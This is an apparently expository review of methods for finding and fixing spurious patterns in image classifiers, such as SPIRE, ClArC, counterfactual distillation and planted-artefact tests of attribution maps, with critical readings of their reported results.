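*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) introduces SPIRE, a method that keeps the original training images and adds edited ones. It uses COCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. SPIRE finds spurious patterns the network may be relying on without attribution maps, by hiding one kind of object and counting how often the network's prediction about another changes. Hiding the people in photographs of tennis rackets changed the prediction about the racket 63% of the time. The network detected 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in photographs without. In one photograph, the network missed the racket once the person was removed and still detected a racket when only the person was left, although a gradient map could have led a reader to think that the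 network did not rely on the person.

SPIRE then adds images until the person no longer predicts the racket. Suppose that half of 200 training images show a racket, and that a person appears in 90% of the racket images and 10% of the others:

| Image contains | Original | Added by removing an object | Added by inserting an object | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racket and person | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
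| Racket only | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

A grey box covers each removed object. Half of the 80 images with a box contain a racket, so the box gives no clue to the label. Simply covering the people in racket photographs would have put grey boxes on racket images alone and so created a new artefact. (SPIRE lacks this safeguard when the two objects usually appear apart.)

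The correction worked well on a network that distinguished runways from streets. Before the correction, hiding the aeroplanes changed the network's answer on 50.7% of runway images. SPIRE raised average precision from 48.9 to 83.2 on a balanced mix of images with and without aeroplanes, but lowered it from 95.0 to 92.8 on the original mix. Reliance on aeroplanes therefore probably explained much of the original difference in average precision between the two mixes.

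The gains were small on the whole of COCO. Among about 2,700 pairs of objects, SPIRE found 29 in which hiding one object changed the network's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Correcting for all 29 raised average precision on the balanced mix from 46.2 to 47.3. Plumb and colleagues also tested the network on UnRel and SpatialSense, two new sources that show objects in unusual settings. Average precision rose from 38.9 to 41.3 on UnRel and from 20.3 to 20.7 on SpatialSense, where the gain was smaller than its standard deviation across trials. The average difference in detection between images with and without the suspected objects shrank by only 14%. Most of the reliance therefore seems to have survived the correction, so the small gains don't show that these objects matter little.

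A strong correlation in the training data does not by itself justify a correction. Plumb and colleagues built strongly correlated training sets for 13 pairs of objects, but the networks for five pairs lost little or no accuracy on balanced images, so balancing the training data for those five could have done little to narrow an accuracy gap.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Some artefacts are hard to cut out of an image or paste into one. Class artifact compensation (ClArC), from Anders and colleagues, can work instead on activations, the numbers that one of the network's inner layers computes for an image. It needs to know which images carry the artefact, and SpRAy's clusters can supply those labels. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of images with the artefact from those of images without it. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v. The projective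 version, P-ClArC, then replaces each activation a with

h(a) = a − v × (v · (a − z))

where z is the mean activation of images without the artefact. Afterwards all images have the same value along v, and nothing changes in the directions at right angles to it.

In the tag example, let the activations be o for the object and t for the tag. If v points along t, and z has t = 0, the projection sets t to zero for every image and f becomes o, which classifies every image correctly. But the direction is easy to get wrong because the tag and the object always agree in the training data. A linear classifier that separates the two tags would therefore weight both features equally, and projecting out that direction would give every training image the same score, whatever its class. To avoid this, Delzer and Bender estimate v within a single class, which requires some images of that class with the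 artefact and some without.

P-ClArC also assumes that every other concept lies at right angles to v, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. If the direction for a hospital's colour cast partly overlaps with the direction for tumour cells, the projection also removes some of the evidence for the tumour.

The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to images of every class and continues training. The extra training is necessary: with the tag fixed at +1, the score o + 3t is positive for every image. A later variant, RR-ClArC, leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the training objective:

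λ × (∇f · v)²

Here ∇f · v is the slope of the score along the artefact's direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For f = o + 3t the slope is 3 and the penalty 9λ, so further training pushes the tag's weight towards zero. (Other methods penalise attribution outside a mask that marks the object.)

### Training on generated counterfactuals

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which uses a generator to make a counterfactual of each existing image. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then decides whether the class has changed. If it hasn't, as with the unsmiling face whose watermark grew bolder, CFKD adds the counterfactual to the training set with the original label. In the tag example, an image with o = t = 1 would become one with o = 1 and t = −1, a combination the training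 data lacked.

The teacher does not need an attribution map or a list of suspected features, so a successful correction supports a diagnosis made from a map only if the counterfactuals changed the feature that the map had highlighted.

Validation images usually contain the same artefact as the training images. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) therefore judge the correction by feedback accuracy. This is the share of counterfactuals on validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. It should rise as the network comes to rely on the features that define the class.

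### Five corrections compared

In an April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD with two baselines that use no maps. Group DRO trains on all the images but gives more weight to whichever combination of class and artefact has had the largest errors. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from each combination. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect the right features and that the last layer gives the artefact too much weight.

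The datasets were the nine versions they had used to test SpRAy. In eight of these, each rare combination of class and artefact had eight training images and two validation images. In the ninth, the ovarian follicles, every combination had at least 93 training images. The starting networks were ResNet-18s trained from random weights. Most classified every training image correctly, including the rare ones, which they had evidently memorised. On the symmetric squares, accuracy was 100% on the training images and 97.5% on the validation images, but 51.1% on a test set with equal numbers of each combination.

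The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, for methods supplied with the true group labels where they needed them. CFKD needs none.

| Task | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
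| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Tumour, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Tumour, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

Delzer and Bender call CFKD the most consistent method because its average accuracy across the four combinations was the highest in six of the nine versions and second highest in two. Its lead is smaller in worst-group accuracy, where CFKD ranked first in four versions and RR-ClArC in three. RR-ClArC also improved on the uncorrected network in all nine versions, while CFKD did so in eight.

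These test images came from the same collections as the training images. The tumour images, for instance, all came from the same two hospitals. The scores therefore measure how the networks perform when one known artefact stops predicting the class. Images from a new source would also differ in other ways.

True group labels are rarely available outside such experiments. SpRAy produced usable labels for five versions. In the next table, the first number is the worst-group accuracy with true labels, and the second is the worst-group accuracy with SpRAy's labels.

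| Task | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares, symmetric | 4.8; 5.0 | 50.3; 49.0 | 37.3; 39.7 | 53.6; 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 50.0; 45.2 | 58.8; 56.0 | 63.0; 32.2 | 81.0; 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 34.1; 18.8 | 4.8; 40.8 | 27.6; 34.6 | 32.6; 12.6 |
| Tumour, asymmetric | 60.5; 57.5 | 75.6; 38.6 | 65.3; 32.2 | 54.9; 34.7 |
| Follicles | 70.8; 66.7 | 66.7; 59.3 | 66.7; 66.7 | 66.7; 45.8 |

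Wrong labels explain some of the losses but not all of the differences. SpRAy's labels for the squares were almost perfect, yet switching to them raised RR-ClArC's result by 22 points on one version and lowered P-ClArC's by 31 points on the other.

Delzer and Bender mainly blame how they had to choose between corrected networks. Both ClArC methods have many settings, including the layer in which to look for the artefact, and the best layer could differ even between two versions of one dataset. They tried many combinations and kept the network with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a rare group has only two images, one image moves that average by 12.5 points. In a symmetric version, a network that gets rare images right only half the time has a one in 16 chance of getting all four rare validation images right, so about six in 100 such networks would do so if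 their errors were independent.

Sometimes a better network than the chosen one was available. On the follicles with true labels, the chosen P-ClArC network had an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test images, while one that differed only in how it estimated the artefact's direction reached 81.1%. DFR and Group DRO have few settings, so a search over them is less likely to find a network that scores well by chance.

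CFKD largely avoids these problems because it adds new images to the rare groups instead of reusing the same eight, and it selects by feedback accuracy instead of relying on two validation images per group. The comparison also favored CFKD in other ways. Its teacher was a network trained on a version of the data without the spurious correlation, and anyone with such data could train on them directly. DFR's inventors recommend retraining on held-out images, but Delzer and Bender had no images to hold out and used 32 of the training images in most versions. The networks usually classified all 32 correctly already, which left almost no error to learn from. On the follicles, DFR had 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and it achieved the best worst-group accuracy of any method.

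The 2026 study also does not independently replicate the CFKD results. Bender is the first author of the 2025 paper, and the average group accuracies for CFKD in the two papers match to the decimal place on all four symmetric versions and the follicles, so both papers probably report the same runs.

### Tracing an error back to the training images

An ordinary attribution map can't highlight an artefact that is missing from the image, although a missing artefact may be exactly why a network fails on a new source. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a way round this, which maps the training images that influenced an answer. It first scores each training image by

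S = cos(∇L(training image), ∇L(test image))

L is the network's error on an image, and ∇L lists how a small change to each weight would alter that error. If ∇L for the training image and ∇L for the test image point in similar directions, S is positive, and another training step on the training image should reduce the error on the test image, whereas if S is negative the step should increase it. The gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels then gives a map of the regions responsible for this effect.

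When a network mistook a sheep for a dog, the two most harmful training images were a Dalmatian and a photograph of a dog with a sheep. In the second, the training map highlighted the dog. Another network was trained to tell sheep from cows on images in which every sheep came with a red patch, and it often misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. On one such test image, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, which didn't reveal the cause, while the training map highlighted the patch.

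The paper's numerical check takes a single training step on a single masked image, although the paper describes it as masking training images and retraining. The check uses 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, each with a test image and an image that should help the network classify it. For each pair, the researchers kept the most influential pixels of the helpful image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average colour, took the training step and measured the error on the test image. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the error by 0.078, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage over random pixels was statistically significant when between 10% and 60% of the pixels were kept, but not at 70%. The margins of error are probably too narrow, because the 1,000 pairs share only 50 test images.

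The maps tend to highlight pixels that matter for one small update, but that doesn't show that those pixels caused an error over a whole course of training. To test that for the sheep, one would cover the patch in every training image, train a new network from scratch, and count how many of the sheep that the original network misclassified it classifies correctly.

### Other reasons for success or failure

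A correction has to raise accuracy on images from the new source, because a gap can also narrow without any improvement. Plumb and colleagues describe a hypothetical correction that lowers accuracy on the easier images until it matches accuracy on the harder ones. If a network goes from 95% with the artefact and 60% without it to 60% on both, the gap disappears but accuracy improves on neither group.

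Even then, the correction may have helped in some other way. Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on squares and smiling faces with no built-in correlation between artefact and class, and it still improved the networks. They suggest that it corrected other, unknown artefacts, though extra images with reliable labels might help a network trained on so few examples anyway. As a control, they used the same kind of image generator to vary the training images without targeting any weakness of the network. On the smiling faces where artefact and class were strongly correlated, this raised average group accuracy from 51.3% to 63.1%, about two fifths of the gain from CFKD, which reached 79.6%. The control achieved less than a tenth of CFKD's gain on the squares and none of it on the other three datasets.

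In another control, Bender and colleagues used a teacher that accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random, and the network did no better than guessing. They conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from having more images. But the generic variation is the fairer comparison, because random answers put wrong labels into the training set, which would do harm by itself.

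For the ClArC methods, a similar control would be to remove a random direction, or the direction of a feature that the network ignores, and see whether accuracy on data from the new source rises as much as it does after the correction. Retrained networks differ a little by chance, so both the correction and the control need several runs.

A diagnosis also implies which images should improve. If a network used people to detect rackets, correcting this should raise accuracy on images of rackets without people and lower it somewhat on images of rackets with people, where the shortcut had been useful. SPIRE had both effects. If extra data had simply improved the network in general, accuracy would more likely have risen on both kinds of image.

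A failed correction is at least as ambiguous as a successful one. On the asymmetric tumour images, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Someone who had tried only CFKD might have concluded that the hospital's colour cast was harmless, but Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on the same network to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender could not tell from the counterfactuals what had gone wrong, partly because it takes an expert to judge whether an altered tissue image still shows a tumour. The result can also depend on which generator produces the counterfactuals. On the symmetric tumour images, Bender and colleagues' own generator raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, but of the three others they tried, one left it unchanged and two lowered it.

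A correction can also remove the right artefact without closing the gap, because the retrained network learns another artefact. This may have happened when Dhont and colleagues blacked out everything but the lungs and the gap on Spanish radiographs remained. Repeating the image edits with the retrained network would show whether it still responds to the first artefact, and new maps might suggest what has replaced it.

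## Experiments with artefacts planted by the researchers

If an accuracy gap remains after a correction, the map that prompted the correction may have been wrong, or the network may have switched to another artefact. With a real dataset, these explanations are hard to tell apart because nobody knows everything the network could have learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting an artefact themselves. For example, they paste a tag onto the training images of one class, train a network, confirm that it depends on the tag, and then check whether the maps highlight the tag. They also train networks on unaltered images for comparison.

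### What a planted artefact can measure

Researchers need to check that the network depends on the tag, because networks sometimes don't use a cue they could have learned, as seems to have happened with some of Plumb and colleagues' networks. If a network doesn't use the tag, a map that doesn't highlight it is correct.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, check for dependence with a spurious score. They take images that the network does not assign to the artefact's class, add the artefact, and compute

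spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to the artefact's class

In the earlier two-feature example, suppose the tag stands for class +1 and the untagged images have o = −1. For f = o + 3t, adding the tag raises f from −1 to 2, so every image switches class and the spurious score is 1. For f = 3o + t, adding the tag raises f only from −3 to −2, so no image switches class and the spurious score is 0.

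With both kinds of network, and each image in two versions, there are four combinations:

| | Image contains the artefact | Image lacks the artefact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network uses it | A dark artefact is a miss | Nothing to mark, but the map may still look unusual |
| Network ignores it | A bright artefact is a false alarm | Ordinary map, for comparison |

In almost all field cases, the classifier relied on an artefact, and in most of these the attribution map highlighted it. Field cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often maps miss an artefact the classifier relies on, or how often they highlight one it doesn't rely on.

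### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues used hand radiographs sorted into five stages of bone age, knee radiographs graded for osteoarthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a background blur to images from a single class. They called a network "spurious" if its score for one artefact was above 0.85, and "normal" if its scores for all three were below 0.1 in every class. For each condition, they averaged the results of five networks.

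The four attribution methods they tested were the input gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image (50 here), and guided backpropagation lets only positive signals through each ReLU on the backward pass. They compared maps using structural similarity, a score based on local brightness, contrast and pattern that equals 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

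For known artefacts, the researchers compared the maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. They did this for networks that used the tag and, to test for false alarms, for networks that ignored it.

| Method | Hands, uses tag | Hands, ignores tag | Knees, uses tag | Knees, ignores tag | Dogs, uses tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
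| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A good score in the "uses tag" columns doesn't by itself show that a method can detect whether a network relies on the tag. Guided backpropagation scores best there, but its maps also resembled the tag-only map when the network ignored the tag. On the dogs, gradient maps from networks that ignored the tag matched the tag-only map slightly better than those from networks that used it. Someone looking at one such map could hardly tell whether the network had used the tag.

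The similarity score may account for part of this. A tag-only map is blank almost everywhere, so any mostly dark map will resemble it to some degree, whether or not the tag is bright. The comparison between networks is therefore more informative than the absolute values, and the clearest difference in the table is for integrated gradients on the hands (0.67 against 0.46).

Blur was much harder. The next table gives the similarity between maps of blurred images and an ideal map that marks only the blurred background. It also gives the measure for unknown artefacts, which compares the two kinds of network on images *without* the tag. A high value of this second measure means that the maps of untagged images give no warning. The three numbers in each cell are for hands, knees and dogs.

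| Method | Blurred images against ideal map | Untagged images, tag network against normal network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.21; 0.13; 0.29 | 0.37; 0.32; 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.20; 0.18; 0.30 | 0.39; 0.33; 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19; 0.17; 0.31 | 0.35; 0.35; 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.13; 0.31; 0.35 | 0.75; 0.66; 0.64 |

No method marked the blur well, but it is unclear how badly they failed. An appendix to the paper gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for similar comparisons on blurred hands and does not explain the difference.

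Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last column that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. That conclusion fits guided backpropagation, but the other three methods score between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so their maps did change. How much of that change is due to the tag depends on how similar the maps of two normal networks are when the networks differ only in their random starting weights. If that similarity is also about 0.37, the tag had no detectable effect on the maps of untagged images, but if it is 0.9, the effect was large. Even then, an auditor would usually have no normal version of the network for comparison.

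The paper also tests two kinds of explanation that are not pixel maps. The first, TCAV, measures how sensitive the network's prediction of a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, but not the blur. The scores for anatomical concepts such as the wrist did not reveal that the network used a tag. The second ranks the training images by their influence on an answer, and it worked only if the test image contained the artefact.

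TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the maps did, but this may depend on the images used for the audit. In *ICON decomposition* (2026), the researchers planted a microscope lens and a timestamp at controlled rates in images for skin-cancer classifiers. Concept vectors like TCAV's, and simple probes, flagged artefacts that a network had never learned if those artefacts were correlated with a class in the audit images. The paper's new method assigned less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers to the lens when the network had not learned it.

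### What readers did with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before, though 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The researchers told only some of them that the classifier might rely on spurious features. The table gives the median answers.

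| Explanation | Not told, normal network | Not told, spurious network | Told, normal network | Told, spurious network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious network. SmoothGrad maps did raise some doubt, however. People who had them gave a normal network a median answer of 4 and a spurious one a 3, while people who saw only predictions gave the spurious network a 4. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and an answer like that would not keep a bad classifier out of a hospital. The warning did not change the median answer of people who had SmoothGrad maps, so not knowing about the artefact can't have been the only obstacle.

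### Why it matters which images the auditor has

Suppose a network computes the score f = o + 3t, where o represents the object and t the tag. For an untagged image, t = 0, so weight times value gives the object all of the attribution and the tag none. The map shows no sign that the network relies on the tag, but it is correct, because the tag contributed nothing to this score. The attribution method is therefore not necessarily at fault when it fails on untagged images. A faithful map explains one prediction, and the auditor doesn't have the tagged image needed to reveal the network's reliance on the tag.

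A gradient map could in principle reveal more, since the slope for the tag is 3 even when t = 0. But in a deep network, the units that detect a tag may be inactive when there is no tag, and then a small change to the corner pixels doesn't change the score.

Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for the class that the artefact indicates. If the tag indicates a hand before puberty, a map for "late puberty" may not highlight the tag, particularly if the method discards negative evidence, as Grad-CAM does.

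So the paper's "unknown" condition combines two problems, not knowing about the artefact and not having images that contain it. One often occurs without the other. Someone who audits the network with its own training data would see the tag in every image of the affected class, just as the people who examined the PASCAL horses saw a tag in about a fifth of the horse images. The negative result applies best to a hospital that buys a finished classifier and tests it on its own radiographs, which don't carry the seller's tags.

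The positive result is also of limited use, because the maps worked best when the auditor already suspected a tag and could paste it onto images. In that situation, the auditor can measure the tag's effect on the classifier's answers by computing the spurious score directly, without any map.

### Artefacts in chest radiographs

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted artefacts in radiographs from CheXpert and reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart. They added one artefact (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area at the bottom of the image) to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images and to none of the negative ones. The test images had the same artefact at the same rate. The AUC on these test images rose with the rate, to almost 1 at 100%, so a developer who looked only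 at that score would have preferred the worst network.

The researchers' main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artefact's pixels that fall among the brightest 10% of the map. They also correlated each image's maps with and without the artefact, since an explanation should change when the artefact changes the prediction. For both measures, they used only images whose predicted class changed when they added the artefact.

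Among the methods for explaining an ordinary ResNet50, SHAP did best. It was very good at finding the tag but did poorly on the bright lines. This is probably because it scores whole patches, and a small tag fits inside one patch while a thin line crosses many. Attri-Net, a network that produces a map for each disease and bases its prediction on those maps, had the most balanced results. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training data had contained the artefact, consistent with the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found.

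The scoring is doubtful at a rate of 0%, where there was no artefact to learn. Sun and colleagues say that an ideal method should have zero sensitivity there. But if the filter applied at this rate too, it kept only images on which adding a tag changed the network's answer, perhaps because another class already had nearly the same score. A faithful map should mark the tag in those images, because it did affect the predictions.

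The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sun and colleagues always gave the methods images that contained the artefact, and Adebayo and colleagues didn't test SHAP. Sun and colleagues also note that earlier work from Adebayo's group found that many methods could mark a planted background. Even if only 20% of positive images carry the tag, an auditor who looks at ten of them at random has an 89% chance of getting at least one that does. The auditor might not notice the tag, though, and Sun and colleagues did not test human readers.

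### Traces that people cannot see

Even on images without the artefact, maps from networks that rely on it may differ from maps from other networks in ways that no reader would notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, looked for such differences by replacing the reader with a second classifier. They used pictures of simple shapes to train 100 networks that relied on an artefact and 100 that did not. The artefact was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole image. They trained the second classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind, then used it to predict, for each map from the other 60 networks, whether the network relied on the artefact.

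Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score. A score of 0.5 means that the maps contain nothing the classifier could use, a baseline that the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues lack. (For a perfect classifier, the average loss in bits would equal 1 − JS, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of maps, a measure of how far they can be told apart. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because real classifiers fall short of that ideal.)

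With integrated gradients on 3dshapes, a dataset of computer-drawn solids, the classifier often reached 100% accuracy. This included images without the artefact from classes that had never carried it, even though a person could see nothing obvious in their maps. Learning the artefact seems to have changed how the networks handled everything else. Scores were much lower for noise than for the square or the stripe.

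This is evidence that maps of clean images can help reveal an artefact, but it doesn't give an auditor a usable test. The classifier needed maps from 140 networks with known answers, all trained for the same task and the same artefact, so the artefact was already known. It also isn't clear what the classifier detected. Networks that can rely on a square may learn the shapes less well, and a different kind of poor training might leave similar traces.

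### Weaker links and varying strengths

Most of these networks either depended heavily on the artefact or ignored it. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, tested a subtler cue, the background. They used computer-generated images of 82 German traffic signs. Three datasets placed each sign where the traffic code makes it likely, such as a rural setting for a wildlife warning, and three others used random backgrounds. The datasets in each group differed in how much the camera angle varied.

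They measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign. With SHAP, training on realistic backgrounds usually lowered this share, as expected, but only by 0.005 to 0.026. On frontal views, it fell from 0.659 to 0.633 for the larger of two ConvNeXt networks, a recent convolutional design, and from 0.742 to 0.731 for an older ResNet50. Changing the network therefore affected the share several times as much as changing the background, so no fixed threshold could separate good networks from bad. Grad-CAM gave larger differences, up to 0.128, but in two of the nine comparisons the share rose with realistic backgrounds.

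Accuracy stayed above 99% throughout. On frontal views, the larger ConvNeXt trained with realistic backgrounds scored 99.89% on test images with realistic backgrounds and 99.80% on those with random ones. The maps therefore reflected a real dependence on the background, but it lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The share of attribution on the sign also changed for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. It rose by 0.027 to 0.080 when Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of only one shape. They think that a network that has to tell circles from triangles uses the border between sign and background, so some background attribution is normal when recognising shapes. This is plausible, but the single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to distinguish instead of 82, which may account for some of the rise.

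In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the cue in steps. Their method scores named concepts, such as "smiling", instead of single pixels. A model that relates text to images finds pictures that show the concept and locates it in each one. The method then masks that region and records how far the classifier's probability falls. Their main tests also used masking to establish the right answers, which could have favoured their method, so they added an experiment with a planted artefact.

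They put a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, on 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the training images, and trained a separate classifier at each of the eleven rates. For each classifier they computed

Δ = accuracy on clean validation images − accuracy on validation images with blocks at the training rate

Δ starts near zero and becomes more negative as the classifier depends more on the blocks. The average attribution to real concepts fell with Δ. The correlation between the two was 0.85 on CelebA, with 26 concepts, and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes, with 103 concepts. For TCAV, the correlation was 0.27 on CelebA and −0.42 on COCO-Stuff, and none of three versions of another concept method had a positive correlation on both datasets.

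These high correlations do not show that the method found the block, because Tokas and colleagues never scored the block itself. They showed that the classifiers responded less to smiles and hair as they relied more on the block. This is what should happen, but a classifier that had learned little of anything would also respond weakly to smiles. With only eleven points, any measure that declines steadily as the rate goes up will correlate well with Δ. An auditor with a single classifier would also not know what level of attribution to expect from a sound one.

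### Cues with no location

Hide and Seek cannot test a concept such as lighting, because there is no region to hide. Pixel maps have a similar problem. Suppose a network's score is f = o + 3t, with o = t = 1, but t is now a faint trace spread evenly over all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, while the object covers 5,000. Each pixel receives 3/50,176, or about 0.00006, for the trace. The object's pixels each receive a further 1/5,000, or 0.0002. The object therefore appears more than four times as bright as the background, although the trace contributes three quarters of the score. Nearly everyone who saw this map would approve the network, even though the map is right about every pixel.

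Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied traces that cameras and software leave in images, including the marks of JPEG compression. They defined 22 combinations of compression settings, assigned one to each ImageNet class, and recompressed the training images. Each image got its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. As p rose, a ResNet50 trained on these images became more accurate on test images recompressed in the same way. Its accuracy on the original test images hardly changed at first, then fell clearly at high values of p. In effect, they had used marks that people can rarely see to create the gap in accuracy that can appear when test images come from a new source.

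They did not test attribution maps, but the results on blur and noise give little reason to expect the maps to work. Changes in overall brightness are no easier to diagnose, since *Feature salience* (2026) reports that most methods assigned importance by pixel intensity regardless of what the network had learned. A more promising approach is to recompress the test images at random and see whether the classifier's answers change. Dividing the relevance by spatial frequency as well as by position, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with their defect detector, might also help. Newer benchmarks have begun to include such cues. For example, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) adds a colour cast to pictures of clothing, alongside the usual patch and background.

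### How far planted artefacts resemble natural ones

Planted artefacts are usually far stronger predictors than natural ones. Stojnić and colleagues measured the association between compression settings and classes with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. In the planted datasets it was roughly equal to p and went up to 1. The natural association may still do some harm. Training with blurred, greyscale and colour-shifted copies made a ResNet50 less sensitive to the traces and raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. However, such copies would probably help a network recognise drawings even if the traces had no effect.

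Natural backgrounds lie in between. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that networks trained on backgrounds alone classified ordinary images into nine groups with about 40% to 50% accuracy, against 11% for guessing. Networks can use such a cue alongside the object, so maps should be mixed, much like those of the traffic signs. Adebayo and colleagues' thresholds of 0.85 and 0.1 leave out networks with this partial dependence, which may well be the most common kind in practice.

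A pasted tag is also easier to see than many real artefacts because it has sharp edges, sits in the same place every time and covers nothing important. If a method misses the tag, that is a strong reason to doubt it would find a faint scanner pattern, but finding the tag is much weaker evidence that it would.

A planted artefact also has no connection with anything else about the patient, because researchers choose which images receive it. A real chest drain is there because somebody treated the disease, so even a perfect map could leave a reader unsure whether a bright area meant the drain or the disease under it. The backgrounds in the traffic-sign study are closer to the chest drain example, because the link between a wildlife warning and a forest is partly legitimate.

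The "normal" networks in these experiments are normal only in that they were trained without the planted artefacts. Real radiographs already contain markers, borders and differences between machines, and a network trained on the untouched images may have learned to use any of them. If its map highlights a real marker in another corner, the experiment cannot show whether the map is wrong or the network does use that marker.

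## Whether maps show what was learned or what stands out in the image

An attribution map can highlight a marker on a radiograph even if the network has not learned a shortcut. The marker may be a suppressor, which the network uses only to cancel noise elsewhere in the image. Or the map may be bright there because white lettering stands out on a dark radiograph, regardless of what the network learned.

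### Features that help without predicting the label

Suppose a network takes two measurements from a photograph. The brightness of the animal, x₁, depends on the label y (+1 or −1) and on the lighting, d. The brightness of the wall behind it, x₂, depends only on the lighting:

x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

If the lighting is independent of the label, the wall alone predicts no better than guessing. The animal's brightness alone is unreliable, because strong lighting can outweigh the label. Subtracting one from the other removes the lighting:

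f = x₁ − x₂ = y

The best weights are therefore 1 and −1, which classify every image correctly. The wall is a suppressor. On an image with y = 1 and d = 2, weight times input is 3 for the animal and −2 for the wall. The wall gets 40% of the absolute importance even though it is independent of the label, and a reader of the map would probably conclude that the network had learned to recognise backgrounds.

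Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from the same equations and then let the noise in the two features agree only partly. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear classifier has

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

The suppressor can therefore have the larger weight, sometimes more than twice the other, so keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all gave the suppressor some importance whenever the noise was correlated, and LRP does the same in a linear model.

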